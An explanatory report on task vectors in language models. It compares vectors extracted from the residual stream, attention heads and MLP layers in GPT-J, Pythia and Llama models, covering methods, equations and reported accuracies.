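# Task vectors from MLP layers compared with task vectors from attention heads

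## Transformer blocks, in-context learning and task vectors

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Training sets the numbers inside the model, its weights. After training the weights stay put, yet the model can often do a task that nobody trained it for, given a few worked examples in the prompt:

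> France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →

A capable model continues with "Lima", although the prompt never mentions capitals. Researchers call this in-context learning (ICL), which *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines as performing new tasks without parameter updates, by conditioning on a few input-output examples.

The model's weights already contain the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru. The examples mostly convey the task, which is to name a country's capital. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, measured how much examples help GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J produced the capital 19% of the time when given only a country and an arrow, and 80% of the time when examples came first.

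Between reading the examples and producing "Lima", the model must form some internal representation of the task "give the capital". A task vector is an attempt to extract that representation as a list of numbers and insert it into a run without examples, so that the model still does the task. Researchers disagree about which part of the model to extract it from.

### What happens inside a block

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector of fixed length (4,096 numbers in GPT-J) and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks (28 in GPT-J). The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every block contains a set of attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and these do not overwrite the stream. They add to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write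 the update at the last token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream at the last token (the final arrow in the prompt above) as it enters block $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the stream as it leaves. The output of attention head $j$ in that block is $a_{\ell j}$ (GPT-J has 16 heads per block), and the output of the block's MLP is $m_\ell$. These vectors all have the same number of dimensions, so a researcher can record one of them in one run and add it to the stream in another. The equation describes the last token because the model computes its prediction from the stream at that position after the final block. It leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that mostly doesn't matter here.

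An attention head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position and turns the comparisons into weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to one. It then takes a weighted average of what it finds at those positions:

$$a_{\ell j} = W_O \sum_{t} \alpha_t \, W_V \, h_{\ell-1}^{(t)}$$

The superscript $(t)$ marks the token position. The matrix $W_V$ compresses each stream vector into a much smaller space (256 numbers in GPT-J), and $W_O$ expands the result back to full length. If a head at the final arrow puts most of its weight on "Paris" and "Tokyo", it copies a compressed mixture of those two positions to the arrow. Once the attention weights are fixed, the rest of the operation is linear.

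An MLP does something else. With $x$ standing for the stream at one position, the standard form is

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a larger set of intermediate values, the neurons. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron, and $W_2$ projects the result back to the stream's length. The formula has no sum over positions. The model applies the same transformation independently at each position, while attention routes information between positions (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a survey). Newer models use variants of the MLP, such as the gated version in the Llama family, which also work on one position at a time.

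In the prompt about capitals, the MLP at the final arrow has access to "Paris" and "Tokyo" only through what heads have already moved to the arrow. Anything its output contains about the demonstrated task is computed from that information. But MLPs also operate at the positions of "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a head in a later block reads the stream there with their contributions included. A head's output at the arrow may therefore already contain the results of a good deal of MLP computation from elsewhere in the prompt.

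### Sequential and parallel blocks

The update equation above holds for all the models discussed here, but it hides a difference in what the MLP receives as input. Write $A_\ell$ for the sum of the head outputs in block $\ell$. In a sequential block, the model adds the attention output to the stream first, and the MLP reads the sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell)$$

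In a parallel block, attention and the MLP both read the stream as it entered the block:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

GPT-J and its larger relative GPT-NeoX run attention and the MLP in parallel. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) gives the block's output as $x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN is layer normalization and FF is the MLP, and describes the architecture as almost identical to GPT-J's. The GPT-NeoX code accidentally gave the two branches separate normalizations, but small-scale tests afterwards showed no effect on performance. The parallel design was meant to speed up training. In an earlier codebase, it raised training throughput by 15%, with comparable loss early in training. The Pythia models, another open family common in this research, have the same layout. In the formula for Pythia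 in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026), both components take the same layer state as input.

Llama models run attention and the MLP in sequence. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, does not list parallel blocks among its main departures from the original transformer. The order is more explicit in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.transformer*, which implements a layer derived from Llama 2. The layer computes the attention output, adds it to the residual stream, and only then passes the normalized sum to the MLP.

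If a head in block 10 brings the decisive task information to the final arrow, the MLP in block 10 can use it immediately in a Llama model, but in GPT-J the first MLP that can use it is in block 11. The MLP in GPT-J's first block receives only the arrow's own embedding at that position, so its output there is the same whatever the examples demonstrate. A head and an MLP with the same block number are therefore at different stages of the computation in Llama models, but at the same stage in GPT-J.

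Replacing a head's output in block 10 changes the output of the same block's MLP in a Llama model but not in GPT-J. Much of the early work on task vectors used GPT-J, so a weak result for MLPs in one of its blocks doesn't necessarily carry over to Llama.

### The first task-vector experiment

In October 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson published their experiment on GPT-J, three sizes of Pythia and three of the original LLaMA, which ranged from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Much of the later work is modeled on their procedure.

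They began with a prompt containing examples of a task, followed by a dummy query, for instance "Plum", and an arrow. They ran the model on it and recorded the residual stream at that last arrow after some block $L$. This vector, which they call $\theta$, is the task vector. The dummy query matters because the arrow's position can draw on the query as well as on the examples. With the real query in place, the vector might simply contain the answer. (They also tried blocking attention to the query, which worked poorly.)

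The second run had no examples, only the real query and an arrow. At block $L$, they overwrote the stream at the arrow with $\theta$, then ran the remaining blocks. They left the stream at the query word unchanged, so heads in later blocks could read the query from there and the model could combine it with the injected task. They chose $L$ by testing different layers on a development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer across models of different depths.

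They tested 18 simple tasks with one-token answers: letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. In all seven models, the patched run kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. For the country-to-capital task, Hendel and colleagues report these accuracies in four of the models:

| Model | Block design | Blocks | Heads per block | No examples | Task vector, no examples | Examples in the prompt |
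|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | parallel | 28 | 16 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 6.9B | parallel | 32 | 32 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 7B | sequential | 32 | 32 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B | sequential | 40 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The vector does worse on some tasks than it does on capitals. When converting letters to lowercase, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 1.00 with examples to 0.46 with the vector, and on English-to-Spanish translation the smallest Pythia model dropped from 0.76 to 0.26. On other tasks the vector did better than the examples. GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet perfectly with the vector but only 86% of the time with examples. Because results vary so much around the 80–90% average, a comparison of two kinds of task vector on a handful of tasks may depend on which tasks are chosen.

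In a further test, the prompt demonstrated one task and the researchers injected the vector of another. With examples that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With next-letter examples and an uppercase vector, it produced uppercase letters 77% of the time. The injected vector can evidently override the examples in the prompt, at least for tasks this simple.

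What the experiment cannot do is locate the task information more precisely than "in the stream at this position, after this block". Hendel and colleagues say themselves that they do not explain how the vector forms or how the model uses it. The arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. Since every block adds to the stream, the stream after block $L$ is a running total:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j a_{kj} + m_k\Big)$$

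where $h_0$ is the embedding of the last token. After 12 blocks of GPT-J, that total contains 192 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Overwriting the stream injects all of them at once. The task information might come from a few heads or from a few MLPs, or it might need several contributions together, and the accuracies in the table would look the same.

### Where a task vector can come from

Based on the equation, a task vector could come from three sources. The first is the whole residual stream, which Hendel and colleagues used in their experiment. This remains common practice. For example, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) takes its vectors from the residual stream after the full layer update. The second source is the output of attention heads. Todd and colleagues' function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a small number of heads.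 The third is the output of the MLPs, taken from one block, several blocks, or selected neurons.

All of these are task vectors, meaning activation vectors that make a model perform a task when injected into a run without informative examples. How well the model must perform is partly a matter of convention. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed when it gives accuracy close to in-context learning and higher than a prompt with no examples. By that standard, GPT-J has a good vector for capitals and a doubtful one for lowercase.

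Confusingly, the name had a different meaning first, and the older meaning is still in use. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues defined a task vector as a difference between two sets of weights:

$$\tau_t = \theta^{t}_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first term on the right is the model's weights after fine-tuning (further training) on task $t$, and the second is its weights before. Adding $\tau_t$ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, and adding several such vectors can give a model that handles several tasks. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses the same definition. Hendel and colleagues deliberately borrowed the name for their activation vectors because the motivation was similar. For GPT-J, a weight difference has some 6 billion entries, requires a training run to produce, and changes the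 model itself, whereas an activation vector has 4,096 entries, comes from running the model on a prompt, and leaves the weights unchanged. Results about one don't transfer to the other, and this report covers only activation vectors.

Most work that takes activation vectors from individual components, rather than from the whole residual stream, has studied attention heads. Todd and colleagues restricted their search to heads from the start because heads are the components that move information between positions. That is a sensible way to study how the task gets from the examples to the last token, but it leaves open whether the heads' output or what the MLPs then compute from it is the better source for a task vector.

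## How task vectors are built from attention heads

Todd and colleagues started from a result similar to that of Hendel and colleagues. They averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average to the stream in a run without examples. When they added it at layer 12, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained some information about the task, but it also included the output of every head and MLP up to that layer. To get a cleaner vector, they looked for a small number of attention heads whose outputs would work better than the whole stream.

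### Scoring each head

The first step is to record what every head outputs while the model does a task. For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues ran the model on a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts, each with ten examples and a query, and averaged each head's output at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The examples and queries change from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes most of the detail about particular words. It keeps what the prompts have in common, which includes their question-and-answer format as well as the task. In GPT-J, this step yields 448 average vectors per task, one for each head.

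Next, they made prompts that keep the format and vocabulary of the originals but no longer demonstrate the task. They did this by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that Tokyo might follow France and Paris might follow Japan. The model answers these prompts correctly less often, although on some tasks it can still guess what the examples were meant to show.

In the third step, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and replaced the output of one head with its average from the first step. The change in the right answer's probability is the causal indirect effect (CIE) of that head:

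$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer $y$, and := marks the replacement. If the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.10 after a shuffled prompt, and 0.14 once the researchers replace the head's output, the CIE is 0.04.

After the replacement, the rest of the model runs as usual, so later heads and MLPs respond to the new output. The CIE therefore measures the head's total effect, including everything that later components do with its output. A head could score well because an MLP two blocks later turns that output into something useful.

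With $T$ tasks and $n$ shuffled prompts per task, the average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of all these scores:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{Tn}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_{t,i})$$

Here $\tilde p_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$. Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks for GPT-J, with 25 shuffled prompts for each. All 18 were abstractive, meaning the answer isn't in the prompt and the model has to recall it from its weights. In an extractive task, such as picking the last item in a list, the model can copy the answer from the prompt. They dropped any task on which GPT-J, given ten examples, did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

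No single head comes close to restoring the task. The best head in GPT-J has an AIE of about 0.053, or five percentage points of probability, and the best head in Llama 2 70B has an AIE of about 0.037. The procedure also tests one head at a time, so it can miss heads that matter only in combination. Because the AIE averages over tasks, it favors heads that help on many tasks over a head that is crucial for one. This problem may be minor, since roughly the same heads scored highly across tasks.

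### From ten heads to one vector

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest AIE, about 2% of the total. Most of these are in the early-middle layers. At the last token they attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, which in a prompt about capitals would be "Paris" and "Tokyo". The function vector is the sum of their averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

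The set $\mathcal A$ of selected heads is the same for every task, and only the averages change. Ten heads is a practical choice because the gain from adding more began to level off around there for most of the 18 tasks, though some kept improving. The number is higher for larger models, with 20 heads in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX, and 100 in Llama 2 70B.

To use the vector, they added it to the stream at the last token of a new prompt:

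$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

They chose a layer about a third of the way through the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Hendel and colleagues had overwritten the stream at this position, whereas adding to it preserves its contents, including any information the model has already gathered there about the query.

In GPT-J, this recipe adds the outputs of all ten selected heads to the stream at layer 9, even though the heads are in different blocks and one is in layer 24. Todd and colleagues justify this by pointing out that all head outputs share the stream's vector space, and that earlier work had swapped neighboring transformer layers with little effect. They also tested adding each head's average output at its own layer. On most of the six tasks, this gave about the same accuracy without examples, but it was worse at English-to-French translation and better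 at putting verbs into the past tense.

### How well the function vector works

Their main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalizing a word, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. The table gives the average accuracy with no examples in the prompt and with shuffled examples.

| Model | Prompt | No vector | Layer average added | Function vector added |
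|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | no examples | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | shuffled examples | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | no examples | 6.7% | not reported | 57.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | shuffled examples | 32.5% | not reported | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | no examples | 8.2% | not reported | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | shuffled examples | 52.3% | not reported | 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so the 57.5% for GPT-J means that the vector recovers a little over half of what in-context learning achieves. Accuracy was about the same without this filter. If an answer is several tokens long, only the first has to be correct.

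Shuffled examples still show the model the format and the kind of word it should produce, which presumably explains why GPT-J gets 39.1% without any vector. A prompt with no examples is a much harder test of how much the vector itself contains.

On 34 further tasks, the averages without examples were lower, at 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect at any layer on a few tasks, including synonyms, sentiment classification, and naming the sport a person plays.

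The vector also works in prompts formatted differently from the ones it was extracted from. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other question formats without examples, and the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. Given an ordinary sentence of the form *The word "x", means*, GPT-J continued with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. So the vector must contain more than the format that the extraction prompts share, which averaging leaves in.

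Accuracy is highest when Todd and colleagues add the vector in the early and middle layers, and it drops sharply around two-thirds of the way through the model. They conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers, which then carries out the task. A vector that simply pointed toward the answer should work just as well near the end, because the residual stream would carry it to the output unchanged. If they are right, the heads supply a task representation that other components still have to use, and the MLPs are obvious candidates.

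### Is the vector just a list of likely answers?

A function vector might merely raise the probability of all capital cities at once and leave the rest of the computation to select the one that goes with Peru. Todd and colleagues investigated this by decoding the vector, or passing it through the model's final step as if it were the last state of the stream. For capitals, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. For the past tense, they included "received", "changed" and "killed". The English-to-French vector decoded to fragments with no clear meaning.

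They then tried to rebuild each vector from its decoded vocabulary. By numerical optimization they found a new vector whose decoded distribution matched the original on its top 100 tokens, and another that matched it on all 50,000 or so. If the vocabulary were all that mattered, the rebuilt vectors should work as well as the original. The following accuracies are for GPT-J without examples:

| Task | Original function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
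|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 tokens are clearly not enough, except perhaps for capitals, where they preserve most of the effect. The full vocabulary recovers nearly all of the accuracy on English to French and about four-fifths on antonyms, but only a third on the past tense. The drop for capitals from 58.1% to 29.0% is hard to interpret because both figures vary by 15 points or more between runs. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector contains needed information beyond its top decoded tokens. That seems right, although the vocabulary accounts for much of the effect on some tasks.

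Antonyms provide a separate argument. Suppose the vector worked by shifting each word's representation by a fixed amount $v$, so that "big" plus $v$ gives "small". Antonyms run both ways, so "small" plus $v$ must also give "big":

$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

A single antonym vector works in both directions, turning "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". Adding the same nonzero shift to both words can't do this, so the model must combine the vector with the query nonlinearly.

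Function vectors can sometimes be combined by addition and subtraction. For lists of countries, Todd and colleagues computed a vector for "capital of the last country" by adding the vectors for "copy the last" and "capital of the first" and subtracting the vector for "copy the first". In GPT-J, this composed vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% for in-context learning. But the composed vector for translating the last word into French scored only 6%, and in Llama 2 13B the composed capital vector scored 37%, compared with 73% for the extracted one.

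### Why the MLPs are missing

The ranking shows which heads matter more than other heads, but none of these results compare heads with MLPs. Todd and colleagues excluded MLPs from the start and never computed an average indirect effect (AIE) for one, although the formula would apply equally well to an MLP's output.

The reason given for building task vectors from attention heads is that only heads move information between positions. This makes sense for studying how the task reaches the last token, but someone who wants the most effective vector has no particular reason to leave out what the model computes after the information arrives there.

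The paper compares the function vector with only one other source, the layer average, which does include MLP outputs. Without examples, the function vector reaches 57.5% and the layer average 9.5%. But adding a complete average state to the existing state may be a poor way to use it. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the stream instead and got GPT-J to 72% on capitals. Their tasks and prompts were different, so a proper answer requires testing both methods in one experiment.

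### A trained weight for every head

Saglam, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, ran such an experiment in the course of testing a method of their own. The function vector rests on two decisions that Todd and colleagues made themselves: how many heads to include, and to count all of them equally. Saglam and colleagues leave both to gradient descent. Their Learnable Task Vector gives every head in the model a trained weight $\phi_{\ell j}$ and forms a separate weighted sum in each layer:

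$$v_{\ell} = \sum_j \phi_{\ell j}\, \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The method adds each layer's weighted sum of head outputs to the residual stream at that layer. For GPT-J, it uses 448 weights, one per head, and 28 sums, one per layer. Setting the weights to one for the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected and to zero for the rest gives the version of the function vector that they injected layer by layer.

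Training happens separately for each task. At every step, the procedure averages the head outputs over 100 prompts with five correct examples each, and applies the current weights. It injects the result while the model reads other prompts with shuffled answers, and adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more likely:

$$\mathcal L(\Phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log f(y_i \mid \tilde p_i;\, v_\Phi)$$

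The model's own weights stay frozen. Shuffling the answers prevents the model from learning the task from the prompt, so the vector has to supply it. The optimization takes around 120,000 steps on language tasks, whereas a function vector requires only forward runs of the model.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* uses the confusingly similar name Learned Task Vectors for vectors that it trains directly instead of assembling from head outputs.

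Saglam and colleagues tested GPT-J on 15 language tasks, each with no examples and with five shuffled examples, for a total of 30 evaluations. The Learnable Task Vector was the most accurate method in 29 of them, and in 19 its lead over every other method was statistically significant. The table shows some of the results for prompts with no examples. "Residual stream" is the method of Hendel and colleagues, and the last row is the mean over all 15 tasks.

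| Task | No vector | Residual stream | Function vector | Learnable Task Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.0% | 25.4% | 23.4% | 53.5% |
| Antonym | 2.3% | 29.6% | 35.2% | 53.5% |
| Product to company | 0.0% | 28.7% | 29.3% | 66.4% |
| Landmark to country | 0.0% | 69.9% | 60.9% | 71.1% |
| Person to occupation | 0.0% | 8.1% | 4.3% | 36.3% |
| Sentiment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
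| Find the location in a sentence | 6.6% | 27.2% | 37.9% | 27.3% |
| Mean of 15 tasks | 3.2% | 26.3% | 24.5% | 41.2% |

The function vector outscored the Learnable Task Vector on only one task, extracting a place name from a sentence, where it led by about ten points. With shuffled examples in the prompt, the mean scores were 42.5% without a vector, 53.3% with the function vector and 65.6% with the Learnable Task Vector.

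The function vector does not outperform the residual stream overall here. This suggests that its large advantage over the layer average had a lot to do with how Todd and colleagues injected the average, and less to do with heads being a better source than the full stream.

Second, the same function vector method gets 23.4% on English to French in this experiment and 44.7% in the original, both with GPT-J. Saglam and colleagues count all queries, including those that GPT-J gets wrong even with examples. Todd and colleagues filter those out, but they found that the filter made little difference, so it probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The experiments also use different numbers of examples, five here and ten in the original. Since one method's accuracy can vary this much between papers, comparing accuracies across papers is a poor way to decide which component makes the better vector.

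The Learnable Task Vector uses all the heads, injects at every layer, and is trained on the correct answers. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these advantages contributes to the improvement from 24.5% to 41.2%. Injecting at every layer probably contributes. Saglam and colleagues credit this for the good performance of another baseline, In-Context Vectors, which also has a separate vector for each layer and averaged 31.1%.

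Both figures come from the outputs of attention heads in one model, so an MLP task vector could outperform the function vector by a wide margin and still do worse than the best vector the heads can provide. Comparing a trained vector from one source with an untrained vector from the other would also be unfair. Weights could be trained for MLP outputs too, which would make the comparison fair.

### The regression experiments

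Saglam and colleagues argue that earlier methods work only on text, and they test this with small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on numerical functions. The prompt is a list $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$ that ends with a new input, and the model has to predict the function's value there. In the simplest case, $f(x) = w^\top x$, where $x$ and $w$ each have 20 entries and every prompt has a new random $w$. The other cases are small neural networks and linear functions in which most entries of $w$ are zero.

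Shuffling the answers is a bad way to hide the task from a model trained on linear functions. A shuffled prompt generally doesn't fit any linear function, so besides hiding the task, it gives the model an input unlike its training data. The researchers instead used long prompts to disrupt in-context learning. The model was trained on at most 41 examples, so its positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the prompt, were never adjusted for longer prompts, and its predictions get worse on them.

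These models have 12 layers with eight heads each, so the Learnable Task Vector consists of only 96 trained weights. Training these weights on prompts with 56 examples kept the error low on prompts with as many as 101. The function vector also helped somewhat on linear functions. It had an effect in preliminary tests, and using 35 heads instead of ten and injecting it in three layers improved it further. In-Context Vectors made the predictions worse.

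Saglam and colleagues also tried LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional parameters. It adjusted about 197,000 parameters, compared with 96 for their vector, but brought no notable improvement. They take this as evidence that their vector works by encoding the task rather than as a form of fine-tuning.

That inference is less secure than it looks. In the language experiments, the prompt doesn't demonstrate the task, so a vector that restores performance must contain the task. In the regression experiments, the long prompts still contain correct examples, so the vector may be helping the model cope with unfamiliar positions while the model infers $w$ from the examples as usual. LoRA's failure doesn't rule this out. The regression results show that suitably weighted head outputs can correct a fairly serious malfunction, but the language results are better evidence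 about task representations.

Saglam and colleagues plotted the trained weights and found values between −3 and 3, with no visible pattern to indicate which heads matter. Some of what they plotted may be left over from the random start, because they drew the starting values from a standard normal distribution, nearly all of which lies in that range.

### Which heads matter

The AIE gives a clearer picture, and Todd and colleagues used it to check whether the heads in the function vector are simply induction heads. Earlier research had identified induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If token A came before token B earlier in the text, then at the next A an induction head attends to B and helps the model predict B again. The suspicion was plausible because induction is a natural explanation for in-context learning, and the heads in the function vector also attend to the outputs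 of earlier examples.

To find out, they fed GPT-J sequences of random tokens with repeats and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (its induction score). Three of the ten heads scored high, at 0.49, 0.56 and 0.31, where 1 would mean all of the head's attention. Other heads among the ten attended to the answers in prompts with examples but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens. Several heads with high induction scores also had a low AIE. Copying heads therefore contribute to the function vector but do not fully account for it.

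*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies different attention heads for task recognition and task learning. In a sentiment task, task recognition means working out that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and task learning means choosing between them. Task-recognition heads keep the last token's state within a subspace associated with the task, while task-learning heads rotate that state toward the output direction of the correct label and away from the incorrect ones. Each group is much better at its own function than randomly chosen heads, and the pattern holds across several models.

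The researchers then build task vectors as Todd and colleagues did, but separately for each group. They average the output of each of the top 3% of task-recognition or task-learning heads over 50 prompts with eight examples each, and sum the averages. They then add the resulting vector at the middle layer, layer 16 in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, in a prompt without examples. They measure task recognition separately from accuracy because a model can recognize a task without answering correctly. On a balanced task with two labels, a vector that only gets the model to answer with one of the labels will reach about 50% accuracy, even though it contains no information about how to choose between them. An MLP task vector could get a decent score in the same way.

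The choice of heads also depends on whether the prompt presents a task, such as naming capitals, through examples or an instruction. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares function vectors from the two kinds of prompt and finds that they don't amount to a common representation of the task. The mechanisms overlap only in part, and the heads identified with one kind of prompt are asymmetrically relevant to the other. Still, combining the two representations is beneficial, which may help explain why people get better results when they write an instruction and add examples.

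The same study found that function vectors from instructions work better in post-trained models, which have had further training after the initial training on text. It also found that an instruction vector taken from a post-trained model can steer the base model, which has not had that further training.

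## Why an MLP might hold a stronger or a weaker task representation

There are three reasons to expect an MLP's output to represent the task more completely than any head's output, though each is only partly right. An MLP can combine the outputs of many heads, whereas the heads in a block run in parallel and can't read each other's outputs. An MLP also has many more weights than a head, and it can write in any direction of the residual stream.

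### Combining what the heads bring

Suppose two heads write outputs $a$ and $b$ to the stream, each equal to 0.6 when the examples in the prompt fit a task and 0 otherwise. A neuron in a later MLP computes $5 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Head A | Head B | Sum of the heads | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
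| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The neuron fires only when the two heads' outputs agree, and neither output alone contains that information. Patching one head at a time into an uninformative prompt leaves the neuron at zero, so neither head has any effect through it. Patching the neuron directly gives the full effect of 1.0.

But patching both heads at once also works. The sum rises to 1.2, and the neuron computes 1.0 by itself. The conjunction is therefore a good argument for an MLP over a single head, but a much weaker one for an MLP over a well-chosen group of heads. It doesn't contradict the hypothesis of Saglam and colleagues that a weighted sum of all the heads can represent a task, as long as the vector is inserted before the MLP that uses it.

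Averaging can instead make the MLP's task representation the stronger one. Suppose each of two heads writes 0.8 in half of the extraction prompts and 0.2 in the other half, and both are high on the same prompts. Their average sum is 1.0, and a neuron given this average outputs zero. On the individual prompts, the neuron outputs 3 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to 1.5. The averaged neuron output therefore keeps a signal that the averaged head outputs no longer trigger.

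MLPs in trained models combine inputs this way. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a small transformer that does modular addition, where 5 + 4 gives 2 if the modulus is 7. Attention brings the two numbers to the equals sign, and the final MLP computes the answer from both.

Addition in GPT-J is harder to attribute to heads or MLPs alone. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), patching 20 of the model's 448 heads restores more than 80% of the effect of patching them all. But the heads that carry the sum $a+b$ rely mostly on MLPs in earlier blocks, so a vector built from those heads would contain the result of MLP computation.

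Some tasks may not need a neuron that detects a conjunction of conditions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) attributes factual recall to additive mechanisms. For example, if one component raises the score of everything associated with Peru and another raises the score of every capital, Lima gets both increases and ends up with the highest score.

### MLPs as key-value memories

The idea that an MLP adds stored knowledge comes from a particular way of reading its formula. Call the rows of $W_1$ keys, $k_i$, and the columns of $W_2$ values, $v_i$. Leaving out the biases, the output is

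$$m = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Each neuron compares the stream $x$ with its key and adds its value to the output in proportion to the resulting activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the keys detect patterns in the text and the values promote tokens that tend to follow those patterns.

They tested this on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 training fragments that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upward they were more often about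 meaning. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "part of" relations, in fragments about a sports team, an Indian delegation and a list of films.

An MLP task vector needs something like a neuron that responds to a relation between words, whichever words they are. Such a neuron might detect that the examples pair countries with capitals and write an output that helps with all such pairs. A neuron that responds only to the last token can't distinguish between tasks, because every prompt ends with the same arrow.

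The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into scores over the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the one following the fragment that most activated the neuron. The tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and agreement rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from every neuron's top token. An MLP's output therefore usually combines hundreds of values. In the early and middle layers, where function vectors work best, there's little reason to expect that output to decode into a list of likely answers.

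The sum above only rewrites the formula, so no experiment can refute it. Researchers have disputed whether the values amount to knowledge. Some had built a stronger claim on the key-value account. They held that a model recalls a fact, such as the capital of Canada, through its MLP weights, and that one can find the handful of neurons responsible and edit the fact there. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined this claim and found that the same methods locate grammar just as well. In BERT, an older language model, "this" and "that" share one such neuron, and "these" and "those" share another.

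Edits also failed tests that a change in knowledge should pass. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital, but a prominent editing method did not achieve this. Niu and colleagues call the thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and argue that MLPs store patterns of token use.

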